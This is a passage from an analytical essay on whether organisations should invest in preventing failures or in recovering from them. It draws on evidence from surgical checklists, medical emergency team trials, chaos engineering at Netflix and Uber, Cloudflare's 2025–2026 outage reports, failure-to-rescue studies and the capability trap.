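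Every team did better with the checklists. Each team was compared with itself, so differences in skill between teams can't explain the result. But the choice of outcome favours the checklists, because the researchers counted critical steps, which a crisis checklist is designed to list.

Other simulations had similar results. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* describes one on a surgical ward, where staff omitted 10% of critical steps with a written aid, compared with 33% without it. In another simulation, set in intensive care, the number of key steps staff completed rose from seven to nine.

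A crisis checklist is both a recovery tool and a partial specification, so it doesn't fit neatly on either side of the dispute. In Hochstein's table, better processes belong to the traditional side and more expertise to resilience engineering. In this trial, the same experts did much better when they had a written process. An organisation that moves effort from prevention to recovery may therefore end up writing more specifications.

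A crisis checklist can be short because its steps, like a software restart, can work whatever caused the failure. A patient's heart can stop for dozens of reasons, but the first steps are much the same for most of them. The team still has to recognise which crisis it is facing, and the checklist is little help if that crisis isn't listed.

### Surprises that somebody wrote

According to NEJM Clinician, the crises in the 2013 trial included severe allergic reactions, air in the bloodstream, and malignant hyperthermia, a dangerous reaction to some anaesthetics. The researchers could use only well-known crises, because they needed to know the right response to score the teams.

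A simulator can present only events that its designers have thought of, even if those events surprise the participants. In *Human Contributions to Safety Data Testbed Flight Simulation Study*, researchers set out to simulate both foreseeable and unforeseeable disturbances, but they took both kinds from events that safety reports frequently document. Even a disturbance that a pilot didn't foresee was therefore already known to others. Applying the results to a failure that nobody foresaw requires assuming that the same skills would work there too, and the airspeed test in the Dutch experiment is a reason to be careful about that assumption.

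Simulator trials also measure performance, not lives saved. A team that misses fewer critical steps will presumably save more patients, but a 72% cut in missed steps need not produce a similar cut in deaths, because some patients die even when the team does everything right and others survive a missed step. In a real emergency, someone also has to remember to use the checklist.

### Emergency teams on the ward

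In a trial with real patients, researchers can count deaths, and nobody scripts how the patients fall ill. *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) reported such a trial from Australia. Patients on ordinary wards often show warning signs before a cardiac arrest. A medical emergency team is a group of specialists whom ward staff can call when those signs appear. The staff had written criteria for calling, such as a pulse above 140 or a systolic blood pressure below 90. They could also call if they were seriously worried about a patient who met none of the other criteria.

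The investigators randomly assigned 12 hospitals to introduce a medical emergency team and 11 to carry on as before. According to *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams*, they collected data for two months, spent four months educating staff, and then ran the teams for six months. They counted cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care. Hospitals with the teams had 5.31 of these events per 1,000 admissions, and the others had 5.86 (p = 0.64). The difference is about 9%, but the p-value implies a margin of error several times as large, so the teams may have prevented many of these events or none.

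The new teams led staff to make more emergency calls, with 8.7 per 1,000 admissions compared with 3.1 in hospitals without the teams. But staff called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. For the rest, detection failed before recovery could begin, even though the hospital had a team ready and a written rule for calling it.

*Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* suggests that MERIT's preparation was too short. The paper studied one hospital, which prepared for 12 months and then had 48.7 calls per 1,000 surgical patients. Deaths after major surgery fell there. The study also criticises MERIT for including too few hospitals, given how much they differed.

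*The impact of changes in intensive care organization on patient outcome* describes a Cochrane review that screened nearly 5,000 studies and found only two randomised trials of this kind of service. One was MERIT, and the other found lower hospital mortality with a nurse-led service that supported ward staff around the clock. The reviewers called the evidence inconclusive.

Across both groups of hospitals combined, cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths also fell during MERIT, and nobody has established why. If researchers had studied only the hospitals with new teams, comparing results before and after the teams were introduced, they might well have credited the teams with the improvement. The best-known study of prevention in surgery used this before-and-after design, with no control group.

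### The surgical safety checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the operating team goes through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. Most items are preventive. For example, the team confirms that it has the right patient and the right part of the body, and that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour. A few items prepare the team to recover from a problem, such as checking that fluids are available for a patient who may bleed heavily.

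*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients treated before and after eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist. The study was not randomised. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% (p = 0.003) and the complication rate from 11.0% to 7.0% (p < 0.001). There were only about 60 deaths before and 30 after, so the true fall in the death rate could be anywhere from about a fifth to two-thirds, even if the checklist caused all of it.

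Health authorities adopted the checklist quickly. From July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario made its hospitals publish how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before each hospital introduced a checklist with the three months after, again without randomisation.

| Hospitals | Operations | Deaths, before and after | Complications, before and after |
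|---|---|---|---|
| Four in lower-income countries (2009 study) | 3,810 | 2.1%, 1.0% | 11.7%, 6.8% |
| Four in high-income countries (2009 study) | 3,878 | 0.9%, 0.6% | 10.3%, 7.1% |
| 101 in Ontario (2014 study) | 215,711 | 0.71%, 0.65% | 3.86%, 3.82% |

In Ontario the odds of death fell by 9%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. That rules out anything close to a halving of deaths, but not a modest benefit. If the drop from 0.71% to 0.65% was real and the checklist caused it, about 60 fewer patients died in those three months, which would make the checklist well worth using. The odds of a complication fell by 3%, with an interval from a 10% fall to a 3% rise. A separate comparison of children's operations in Ontario found no improvement in complications.

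The two studies' results on deaths differ less than their headline findings suggest. In the four high-income hospitals of the 2009 study, deaths fell from about 18 to 11, a change that was not statistically significant. Hospitals like these already did much of what is on the checklist. But complications in those hospitals fell by nearly a third, while Ontario's hardly changed, so the standard of care before the checklist can't fully explain the difference between the studies.

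Lucian Leape, a surgeon and a pioneer of patient safety, argued in an editorial on the Ontario study that the checklist probably "was not actually used" and that true compliance was far below the 98% that hospitals reported (quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*). In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), he explained that the checklist's real purpose is to make everyone in the room feel responsible for safety, which takes training and support.

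Leape's favourite example is a project in Michigan to prevent bloodstream infections from catheters in intensive care. It also used a checklist, but the hospitals' chief executives had to commit in writing, and the staff trained and prepared for five months before they began. In another before-and-after comparison, infections fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use. If Leape is right, getting people to act on a checklist for prevention is harder than writing it. MERIT's staff had the same difficulty acting on a written rule for response.

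This explanation has two problems. When they introduced the checklist, 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals ran some special programme or training. Also, nobody independently observed how teams used the checklist, so Leape inferred the poor use partly from the poor results, and anyone who always reasons that way will never find evidence against a checklist.

Results from two hospitals in the 2009 study show how hard it is to identify the cause. At one, complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5% while the share of patients who got antibiotics correctly rose from 30% to 96%, which is a plausible mechanism. At another, staff carried out all six measured safety steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork could explain this, as Leape would expect, but so could chance, or staff taking more care because they knew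 they were in a study. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room didn't account for the improvement, but they accept that they can't fully separate the checklist's effect from the effect of being watched.

According to Health Quality Ontario's *The Challenge of Change*, Atul Gawande, who worked on the 2009 study, suggested other reasons: the Ontario study had too few operations, its cases were not complex enough and it measured results too soon. But the Ontario study had 28 times as many operations as the 2009 study, and its results were similar over longer periods. His point about complexity is fairer, since 61% of the operations were day cases. Among emergency operations, deaths fell from 4.51% to 4.12%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

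Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, answer that the early studies probably exaggerated the benefit, because deaths fell by more than one would expect from all the items on the list combined. They also warn that teams tend to skip the checklist when a patient is at high risk, so a study that includes only patients with completed checklists leaves out many of those most likely to die.

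Results from a Dutch hospital, which the Ontario paper cites, show how strong this bias can be. Staff fully completed the checklist for 39% of operations, and the odds of death in those operations were 77% lower than before the hospital introduced it. In operations where staff completed none of it, the odds were 57% higher than before. Skipping the checklist can hardly explain that increase, since earlier patients had no checklist either. More likely, the teams skipped it in emergencies.

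The available randomised trials have flaws that keep them from settling the matter. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, describes two. In India, researchers randomly assigned 700 patients to surgery with or without the checklist. Fewer patients died in the checklist group, but the total complication rate was no lower, and staff who knew about the study may have carried habits from one group to the other. In Norway, two hospitals introduced the checklist to five surgical specialties in random order. Complications fell across the 4,475 operations studied, but the researchers excluded the 26% of checklist-period operations in which teams hadn't followed the checklist, which could bring back the bias that Urbach and colleagues describe.

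A much larger study from Scotland is more encouraging, though it wasn't randomised. According to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, surgical deaths there fell by 37% in relative terms, with no similar trend among patients who didn't have surgery. The checklist was part of a national safety programme, so other parts of the programme may explain some of the fall. Together, these studies suggest that the checklist does some good, probably most where staff had been leaving out basic steps, but a well-run hospital has little reason to expect its surgical deaths to halve.

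### Trials of resilience programmes

The emergency teams and crisis checklists are ways of responding to failure, but their designers didn't present them as resilience engineering. Evidence on programmes called resilience engineering or Safety-II is much weaker. A PubMed search for randomised trials of Safety-II returned none, though a wider search might find some.

*Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well* reviewed Safety-II tools for health care after searching eight databases in February 2023. It describes practical tools as only "starting to emerge", and its criteria allowed commentaries with no data. *Room for resilience* followed six Dutch hospital teams that used Safety-II to improve a process such as checking patients' medication. The researchers chose the teams partly for their motivation and had no comparison group. Studies of this kind can show how staff adapt and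 where the official procedure doesn't match the work, but not whether fewer patients come to harm, which is one of critics' complaints about Safety-II.

The events that matter most for resilience programmes are rare and therefore hard to study in trials, so the shortage of trials doesn't show that the programmes fail. In an invented example, each hospital has one serious surprise every ten years, every surprise ends badly without a resilience programme, and the programme halves the number that do. Researchers would then need about 180 hospitals for five years to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. At the same rate, the 23 hospitals in MERIT would have had about one such surprise between them during its six months.

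Researchers could still learn a lot from smaller trials. Urbach and colleagues recommend having whole hospitals adopt a programme in random order, so that each one eventually gets it and the late starters serve as a comparison. Researchers running such a trial could count events that are more common, such as deaths after a complication. They could also adapt the airspeed test from the Dutch experiment by giving every team a simulated emergency that the programme had not covered.

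## Records of failures in cloud services and hospitals

Serious surprises are too rare to study in most trials, but records of past failures contain many. Operators of large cloud services sometimes publish detailed accounts of their outages, and hospitals record complications and deaths. Unlike failures in a simulator, which researchers must script, these occurred in real operation.

### Faults in the code that handles faults

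Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, examined 198 failures in five widely used programs that store or process data across many machines and are designed to keep working when a machine or network connection fails. They picked the failures at random from serious ones that users had reported, read the code and the developers' discussions, and reproduced 73 of the failures. They call 48 of the 198 failures catastrophic because all or most users lost their data or their normal access to the system.

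In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software correctly signalled a problem that need not have been serious, such as a hardware fault or a wrong setting, but the code for handling the error then did the wrong thing. Faulty error handling played a part in only 25% of the less serious failures.

| What went wrong after the first fault | Share of catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| The code ignored the error or only noted it in a log | 25% |
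| The code shut down the whole system over a minor error | 8% |
| The programmer had left a note to write the code later | 2% |
| The code was certain to fail the first time it ran | 23% |
| The code contained a more complex mistake | 34% |
| Error handling was not at fault | 8% |

In one case, a database called HBase was splitting a table that had grown too large. It had already removed its record of the old table when an unreliable file system returned an error. The code logged the failure and continued without creating the new tables, so users lost the data. The developers fixed this by having the program try again. In another case, a programmer had written little more than "TODO" where the error-handling code belonged. When the error occurred, a user had to log in to each of 4,000 machines to clear the stuck jobs.

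Yuan and colleagues then wrote Aspirator, a program that searches code for the three simplest mistakes in the table. It would have caught the faults behind 33% of the catastrophic failures in the four systems written in Java. They ran it on nine systems, taking less than 15 seconds for each, and it found 121 bugs and 379 examples of bad practice but also raised 115 false alarms. They reported 171 of the bugs and bad practices to developers, who confirmed or fixed 143. They also ran Aspirator on its own code and found five empty error handlers.

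These results support prevention, since a simple check or a test that ran every line of the error-handling code would have exposed the faults in 58% of the catastrophic failures, without a complete specification. But the faults that started the failures were too varied for anyone to prevent them all, so the systems also needed a way to recover. The recovery code itself needed preventive work, as it did in the verified systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied.

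About a third of the catastrophic failures were much harder to foresee. In one, a computer with faulty memory reported that nearly every block of data it read was corrupt. The file system accepted the reports without checking them, marked good copies as corrupt and lost a large amount of data for all its users.

The percentages are rough. HBase accounts for 21 of the 48 catastrophic failures and a rival database, Cassandra, for two, so a different choice of systems could have changed the results. Given sampling error alone, the share of trivial mistakes could be from about 22% to 49%. Yuan and colleagues cite an older study of an IBM operating system that attributed 36% of high-impact failures to incorrect recovery, far below their own figure of 92%.

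The 92% also doesn't measure how often recovery fails, because errors that the code handled correctly never became failures. Suppose a system has 1,000 minor errors a month, and its code handles 999 of them but the remaining one brings the system down. Faulty error handling would account for every catastrophic failure in its records, even though the code handled 99.9% of errors correctly.

### Causing failures on purpose

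Error-handling code rarely runs, so its bugs can stay hidden for years. *Chaos engineering* is the practice of injecting faults into a running system to test whether the system handles them. Engineers at Netflix pioneered it with a program that shut down machines at random.

*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a more careful method. One part of Netflix's software stores the point where each viewer stopped watching. If it fails, people should still be able to start videos, though they may have to find their place again. To test this, Netflix's testing platform selects 1% of users at random and makes every request to that part fail for them. Another 1% serve as a control group, and the platform compares how many people in each group start a video. Experiments run only in office hours, when engineers are available, and stop early if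 too many customers have trouble.

The experiments revealed time limits that engineers had set wrongly and services that mattered more than their owners had thought, but Basiri and colleagues don't say how many. They also describe a failure that an experiment missed. They had made a service return errors, and the rest of the system coped, but they hadn't tested what would happen if other programs couldn't find the service. In a later incident, all of its servers were missing from the directory that those programs use to find them.

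*Scaling Mobile Chaos Testing with AI-Driven Test Execution* (Marcano, Mikowicz and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that operates Uber's apps as a customer would and is connected to the ride-hailing company's fault-injection system. A trip request passes through about 500 services, most of which should be able to fail without stopping the trip. In more than 180,000 tests, the agent found 23 weaknesses that other tests had missed. Twelve of them could have stopped people from ordering rides or food, or drivers from completing trips. In one case, the failure of a lowest-priority service disabled an important payment feature.

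Marcano and colleagues ran the tests on separate test accounts because a fault in Uber's real system could have stranded a passenger. This made the tests less realistic. The team found most of the weaknesses in the first few months and expects to find mainly new ones in future. Discoveries may have slowed because Uber's system became sturdier, or because the tests ran out of new kinds of fault to inject. The paper doesn't compare outages before and after the programme, so it can't show how many the tests prevented.

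Uber's engineers took a median of 64 days to fix a weakness, compared with a target of one day for a live fault that stops customers from ordering. The repairs were often complicated, but Marcano and colleagues also note that teams put them off because no customer was yet affected. Hospitals delayed switching vincristine to drip bags for much the same reason.

Chaos engineering is a form of verification applied to recovery. The engineer writes a small specification of what should happen when a part fails, then checks whether it does. Most of the enthusiasm for it comes from vendors. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (Fossati, Di Penta and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 practitioners' accounts of chaos engineering, 32 of them from vendors' websites.

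### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors and blocks attacks. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Cloudflare, 2025) describes the company's worst outage since 2019 in unusual detail.

Cloudflare's Bot Management product estimates whether each request to a website comes from a person or a program. It uses a machine-learning model and a file listing the *features*, or traits of a request, for the model to consider. A database query produced a new file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent it to all its machines to keep up with attackers' changing tactics.

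At 11:05 (all times are UTC), engineers changed the database's permissions so that users could see the details of more tables. The query that produced the file retrieved a table's columns without specifying a database, so after the change it also returned duplicates from a second database. The file normally listed about 60 features, but now it listed more than 200.

Cloudflare's Bot Management software had reserved memory for at most 200 features. The program checked for files that exceeded this limit, but it stopped running when a file failed the check. Visitors to Cloudflare customers' websites then saw error pages. An older version of the software kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so websites that blocked bots also blocked real people.

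| Stage | Time | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| From the first errors to an automatic alarm | 11:28–11:31 | 3 |
| Until engineers were confident of the cause | 11:31–13:37 | 126 |
| Until a good file was in place everywhere | 13:37–14:30 | 53 |
| Until all services worked normally | 14:30–17:06 | 156 |

The diagnosis took so long partly because the symptoms resembled an attack. Engineers were updating the database one part at a time, and only the updated parts produced bad files. Every five minutes, the network received either a good file or a bad one, so it kept recovering and failing again, which is rare for an internal error. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, also went down by coincidence. After a recent series of very large attacks, the engineers suspected another.

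The responders first investigated a storage service that was responding badly, but this was a symptom. At 13:05, before they were sure of the cause, they reduced the damage by routing two services around the failing software. Once they had identified the file responsible, they stopped the system from producing new ones, restored an old one and restarted the software.

A specification that required the query to name the database would have prevented this particular mistake. A more general one would have required the software to keep using the last good file whenever a new one was unusable. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published a month later, identifies two places where a safe default would probably have spared every customer. The program reading the file could have fallen back on valid settings, and when Bot Management failed, the software that called it could have let traffic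 through. Like the drip bag, these defaults work whatever causes the mistake, so nobody has to foresee a change in database permissions.

A faster alarm would have saved at most three minutes, while catching the bad file before it reached every machine could have prevented nearly all the disruption. Cloudflare already released new software gradually, starting with its own employees, but it sent out configuration files worldwide within seconds. Testing each file on a few machines first would have slightly slowed the response to new bots. However, engineers were already making the database change gradually, which caused the confusing pattern of failures. A gradual release helps only if somebody monitors where the harm appears, and in this case it appeared in another team's product.

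The engineers spent 126 minutes finding the cause and 53 minutes replacing the file, so faster diagnosis could have saved more time than faster repair. Cloudflare also reports that its security controls kept staff from tools they needed, and that some of those tools depended on the systems that were down. After the repair, a backlog of people trying to log in overloaded the customer dashboard for almost another hour.

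In a 2026 report on the completed plan, Cloudflare says that new coding rules would have stopped this outage and a second one in December before the faulty code was released. One rule bans a command that stops the program when an error occurs. Cloudflare wrote the code and is judging in hindsight, but its claim fits the findings of Yuan and colleagues. Their study also suggests that such a rule has limits, since Java already forces programmers to write handlers for many kinds of error, and some leave them empty. The rule that makes the program fall back on the last good file is therefore more valuable, because it specifies what the program should do after an error.

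### Failures between the parts

In *The demon of the gaps* (Surfing Complexity, 2026), reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein offers a general explanation for slow diagnosis. Engineers divide large systems into parts so that each person needs to understand only one part and its connections to its neighbours. This works well until two parts interact in a way nobody expected. The people responding then have to work out how the whole system fits together, which nobody had needed to know before because of how the work was divided.

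The Cloudflare outage fits this description. The database change was reasonable in itself, and the query had worked as long as its assumption held. The fault lay in the connection between them. Dividing a system into parts makes diagnosis harder, but it can also make diagnosis less urgent by providing places to contain a failure, such as the two where Cloudflare could have used a safe default.

Hochstein wants engineers to study and practise this kind of reconstruction, and doubts that AI tools will help much, because the best human teams find it so difficult. That doesn't necessarily follow, because much of the difficulty is that no single person knows all the parts, whereas an AI system can read the code and logs for many of them at once. At Uber, Marcano and colleagues built a diagnostic tool that ranked the responsible request among its top five candidates 88% of the time. Experienced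 engineers had needed about three hours to find the cause, while non-experts using the tool reported needing less than five minutes. Uber had injected those faults itself, though, so an unexpected interaction like Cloudflare's would be a harder test.

### When the safety measures cause the failure

Cloudflare's second outage began on 5 December 2025, when engineers disabled an internal testing tool with a *kill switch*, a recovery tool that quickly turns off a troublesome rule. In *Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025*, Cloudflare (2025) explains that nobody had ever used the switch on that type of rule. A bug that had gone unnoticed for years then made the software return errors for customers who accounted for 28% of the company's web traffic. Engineers reversed the change, and the outage lasted about 25 minutes.

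In *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2025), Hochstein still calls himself "a huge fan of killswitches" because they give engineers more ways to respond to the unexpected. Cloudflare had successfully used the one involved in this outage several times before. Testing the switch on every type of rule is more sensible than removing it.

Part of the resilience plan caused the third outage. Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, and engineers had automated the risky job of removing old ones, which staff used to do by hand. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) reports that the new program was supposed to request only the addresses awaiting deletion. It left a setting blank, so the server returned every address, and the program began to delete them all.

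An engineer stopped the program 50 minutes after the first deletions, when about 1,100 blocks of addresses, a quarter of the total, had disappeared from the internet. Most customers weren't affected because the program worked through the list gradually. Some affected customers could restore their own service from the dashboard. About 300 blocks had also lost their settings, and engineers didn't finish restoring them until late that evening. Cloudflare was building a system that could have returned everything to an earlier state almost at once, but hadn't finished it. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* that a known risk remains until the work to remove it is complete.

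Hochstein's *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage*, in Surfing Complexity, also discusses a similar failure at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025. An error deleted the records that other programs used to find one of Amazon's databases. Engineers restored the records by 2:25 a.m., but some services took another twelve and a half hours to recover, partly because an automatic health check kept removing working machines until engineers turned it off by hand. The engineers also had no written procedure for repairing another part of the system, so they had to work one out carefully.

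Hochstein concludes that automation removes common failures but introduces rarer ones that can be more severe, so companies should also invest in skilled people and manual controls. His examples support the advice about manual controls, since one such control ended the trouble with the health check, but they are weaker evidence that the new failures are more severe. If automation prevents most ordinary failures, its own faults will make up a larger share of those that remain, even if it never gets more dangerous. Hochstein accepts that automated protections help much more than they hurt.

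### Failure to rescue

In surgery, *failure to rescue* is the share of patients with a complication, such as pneumonia or severe bleeding, who then die. It separates prevention from recovery more clearly than most incident records do. A low complication rate can reflect good prevention, and a low failure-to-rescue rate can reflect good detection and recovery, though either may instead be due to healthier patients.

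Ghaferi, Birkmeyer and Dimick (2009), in *Variation in Hospital Mortality Associated with Inpatient Surgery*, studied 84,730 patients who had general or vascular surgery in American hospitals. They ranked the hospitals by death rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, and compared the best and worst fifths.

| | Lowest-mortality hospitals | Highest-mortality hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who died | 3.5% | 6.9% |
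| Patients with any complication | 26.9% | 24.6% |
| Patients with a major complication | 16.2% | 18.2% |
| Deaths among those with a major complication | 12.5% | 21.4% |

Complication rates were similar, but patients with a major complication were much more likely to die in the worst hospitals than in the best. By a rough calculation, about 4 fewer patients in every 1,000 would die if the worst hospitals matched the best ones' rate of major complications, and about 16 fewer would die if they instead matched the best ones' death rate among patients who had such complications.

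The same three researchers found a similar pattern among 269,911 older patients covered by Medicare, the American public insurance programme. *Complications, Failure to Rescue, and Mortality With Major Inpatient Surgery in Medicare Patients* (2009) reports complication rates of 32.7% in the best hospitals and 36.4% in the worst, and failure-to-rescue rates of 6.8% and 16.7%.

This is some of the best evidence for putting more effort into recovery, at least in surgery. But it compares hospitals with each other, and prevention can be very valuable even when it varies little between them. If every hospital sterilises its instruments equally well, sterilisation can't explain why one has more deaths than another, yet stopping it would be disastrous. The study suggests that the worst hospitals would gain more from better rescue than from catching up on prevention. It doesn't show how much the best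 or worst hospitals would gain from new preventive measures.

Differences in case mix make hospitals' death rates hard to compare. A frail patient is more likely than a healthy one to die of the same pneumonia, and no adjustment captures frailty perfectly. The GlobalSurg Collaborative's *Global variation in postoperative mortality and complications after cancer surgery* (2021) followed nearly 16,000 patients in 82 countries. Patients in poorer countries were several times as likely to die after a major complication. Patients' own characteristics explained about 60% of the variation in these deaths, and the hospital or country about 40%. Hospitals without consistent postoperative care facilities had 7 to 10 more deaths per 100 major complications. Surviving a complication therefore appears to depend on the hospital, but a simple comparison of death rates can exaggerate how much.

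Differences in how hospitals record complications can also distort failure-to-rescue rates. Suppose two hospitals each treat 1,000 patients, of whom 20 develop complications and die. One records complications in 200 patients, so its rate is 10%. The other also counts 200 patients with minor complications that the first ignores, so its rate is 5%, although its patients fared no better. In the 2009 study, major complications seem to account for only about 39 of the 69 deaths per 1,000 patients in the worst hospitals. Staff may have missed or misclassified complications in some of the other patients who died.

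Ranking hospitals by deaths also creates part of the difference in death rates after complications. Some hospitals in the worst group were merely unlucky, and bad luck raises that rate too. The difference doesn't show how to save more patients who develop complications, either. Emergency teams are an obvious approach, but the MERIT trial did not establish that they work.

### What gets counted and timed

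Successful recoveries are often recorded, for example in a report on how engineers ended an outage, but successful prevention usually isn't. A hospital that dilutes vincristine has no record of which patients would otherwise have died. A manager who sets budgets by reading incident reports will therefore see many successful recoveries and hardly any successful prevention. The 23 weaknesses at Uber are a partial exception because somebody recorded them before they caused an outage, but nobody knows how many would have caused one.

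The published records are also an uneven selection. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) collects 950 public incident reports from five cloud systems to test tools for diagnosis and repair. Atlassian, a maker of office software, supplied 429 of them, compared with 120 from Microsoft's much larger Azure. The difference reflects what each company publishes more than how often its services fail. Researchers with access to a company's internal records can work from a less uneven selection. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) cites one earlier analysis of how long engineers took to contain incidents in 20 Microsoft services.

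Reports differ even on the length of a single outage. Cloudflare later put the November outage at about two hours and ten minutes. In its original timeline, most traffic was flowing after three hours and two minutes, and everything worked after five hours and 38 minutes. Tuber and Trumic put the February outage at six hours and seven minutes, but the start and end times in their timeline are an hour closer together. The average length of the company's three outages ranges from 154 to 243 minutes, depending on which figures are used.

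Average outage lengths would be unreliable even if every outage were timed perfectly, because a few long outages dominate them. Suppose that in one year a company has 19 outages of 30 minutes and one of ten hours. The average is about 59 minutes. The next year its engineers repair ordinary outages twice as fast, but two of the 20 outages last ten hours. The average rises to about 74 minutes, and a manager would probably conclude that repair had got worse.

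Good prevention can have the same effect. If the company had prevented 15 of its short outages in the first year, its total downtime would have fallen from 1,170 minutes to 720, but its average repair time would have risen from 59 minutes to 144. Average repair time is one of the two quantities in the availability formula, and a team judged only on it would have scored better by not preventing the short outages.

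## Evidence on whether resilience programmes reduce prevention

Critics fear that resilience *crowds out* prevention, meaning that managers who rely on people to cope with trouble will spend less on avoiding it. Researchers could test this by measuring how much organisations spend on prevention.

### How trust in recovery could weaken prevention

Ale, Hartford and Slater (2019), in *Variability*, describe how resilience programmes could reduce prevention. They wrote the paper for Hazards 29, a conference on process safety, which deals with fires, explosions and toxic leaks in industrial plants. In their account, a manager who assumes that staff will solve future problems avoids paying for a detailed analysis of what might go wrong and for the safeguards that would have followed from it. The savings are immediate, while an accident may be years away. When it happens, it seems like a surprise,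 although the analysis might have predicted it.

They also object to how far people have stretched the word "resilience". A society that can rebuild a collapsed highway bridge is in one sense resilient to bridge collapses, but that is no reason to accept a bridge that is likely to fall down.

The mechanism is plausible, but Ale and colleagues give no figures for any organisation's spending on prevention before and after it adopted resilience engineering. Even a fall in spending wouldn't be enough to show harm, because better recovery makes prevention less valuable, so some cuts are sensible. Cuts do harm when an organisation makes them because it overestimates how well it can recover.

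Suppose a safeguard costs 60 a year and prevents one failure a year that would cost 100. A manager who believes that a resilience programme has halved the cost of the failure will drop the safeguard, since it now seems to save only 50. If the programme has in fact reduced that cost only to 90, the organisation saves 60 a year on the safeguard but loses 90 to the failure, leaving it 30 a year worse off.

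### How firefighting displaces improvement

There is better evidence on how effort moves between preventing problems and dealing with them. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, drew on more than a dozen case studies in industries including cars, chemicals and telecommunications. They describe a feedback loop that they call the *capability trap*:

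1. A plant falls behind its production target, and managers press staff to produce more.
2. Staff find the time by skipping maintenance, training and the search for the causes of defects.
3. Output rises at first, because machines take months to deteriorate.
4. Breakdowns then increase, and mechanics leave planned maintenance to repair them.
5. The plant falls further behind, and the pressure grows.

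A small disruption can start the loop, as an invented example shows. A plant's mechanics have 100 hours a month and spend 50 on planned maintenance and 50 on repairing five breakdowns. Every 20 hours of planned maintenance prevents three breakdowns the following month. In the first month, a rush order takes ten hours from planned maintenance.

| Month | Breakdowns | Hours of repair | Hours left for planned maintenance |
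|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 50 | 40 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 65 | 35 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 72.5 | 27.5 |
| 4 | 8.4 | 83.8 | 16.2 |
| 5 | 10.1 | 100 | 0 |

Losing ten hours of maintenance to the rush order ends planned maintenance by the fifth month. Ten extra hours of maintenance in the first month would have started the same loop in reverse and eliminated breakdowns by the fifth. In this example, the spiral occurs only because an hour of maintenance saves more than an hour of repair. If 20 hours of maintenance prevented just one breakdown, the effect of the rush order would fade.

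Managers often fail to notice the trap because pressing workers for more output seems to succeed. Repenning and Sterman give the example of workers who must find six more hours a week, and who get two by cutting breaks and four by quietly skipping improvement work. The manager sees six hours' worth of extra output, concludes that the workers had been slacking, and presses harder next time. Companies also promote people who rescue troubled projects, and those people then favour others like themselves.

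The chemical company Du Pont provides a rare comparison. In 1991 it found that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders did, yet its plants ran 10–15% less of the time. A team built a computer model of the trap and turned it into a game that let staff experience several years of maintenance decisions in a few hours. Plants that adopted the resulting programme by the end of 1993 did better than 23 comparable plants that hadn't:

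| | Plants with the programme | Plants without it |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in time between pump failures for each doubling of operating experience | 12% | 5% |
| Change in direct maintenance costs | Down 20% | Up 7% |

Repenning and Sterman don't explain how Du Pont chose which plants got the programme, and those plants may have had more enthusiastic managers. Still, the comparison rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that maintenance was improving equally at all the plants.

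At a BP refinery in Ohio that used the same game, one team spent two weeks and $5,000 to stop the wasteful burning of butane, saving $1.5 million a year. Team members had known how to do it for eight years but believed they had no time.

Later work extends the idea. *The Capability Trap* suggests that similar pressures lay behind the fatal collapse of a highway bridge in Minneapolis and affect American health care. MIT Sloan's *What is a firefighting trap?* adds that motivated workers invent private workarounds, which accumulate undocumented and eventually contribute to new crises.

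Resilience could plausibly lead to neglected prevention through workarounds. Hollnagel regards staff's adjustments as an asset, and such adjustments got American hospitals through the shortage of intravenous fluids. But an unreported workaround also hides the underlying fault from the people who could remove it. Prevention can then suffer without anyone deciding to cut its budget. A programme that collects workarounds and passes them to designers could strengthen prevention instead.

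### What voters reward

Governments make a similar choice when they divide money between preparing for natural disasters and helping the victims afterwards. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal spending in American counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004, adjusting for lasting differences between counties and for national swings. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on votes.

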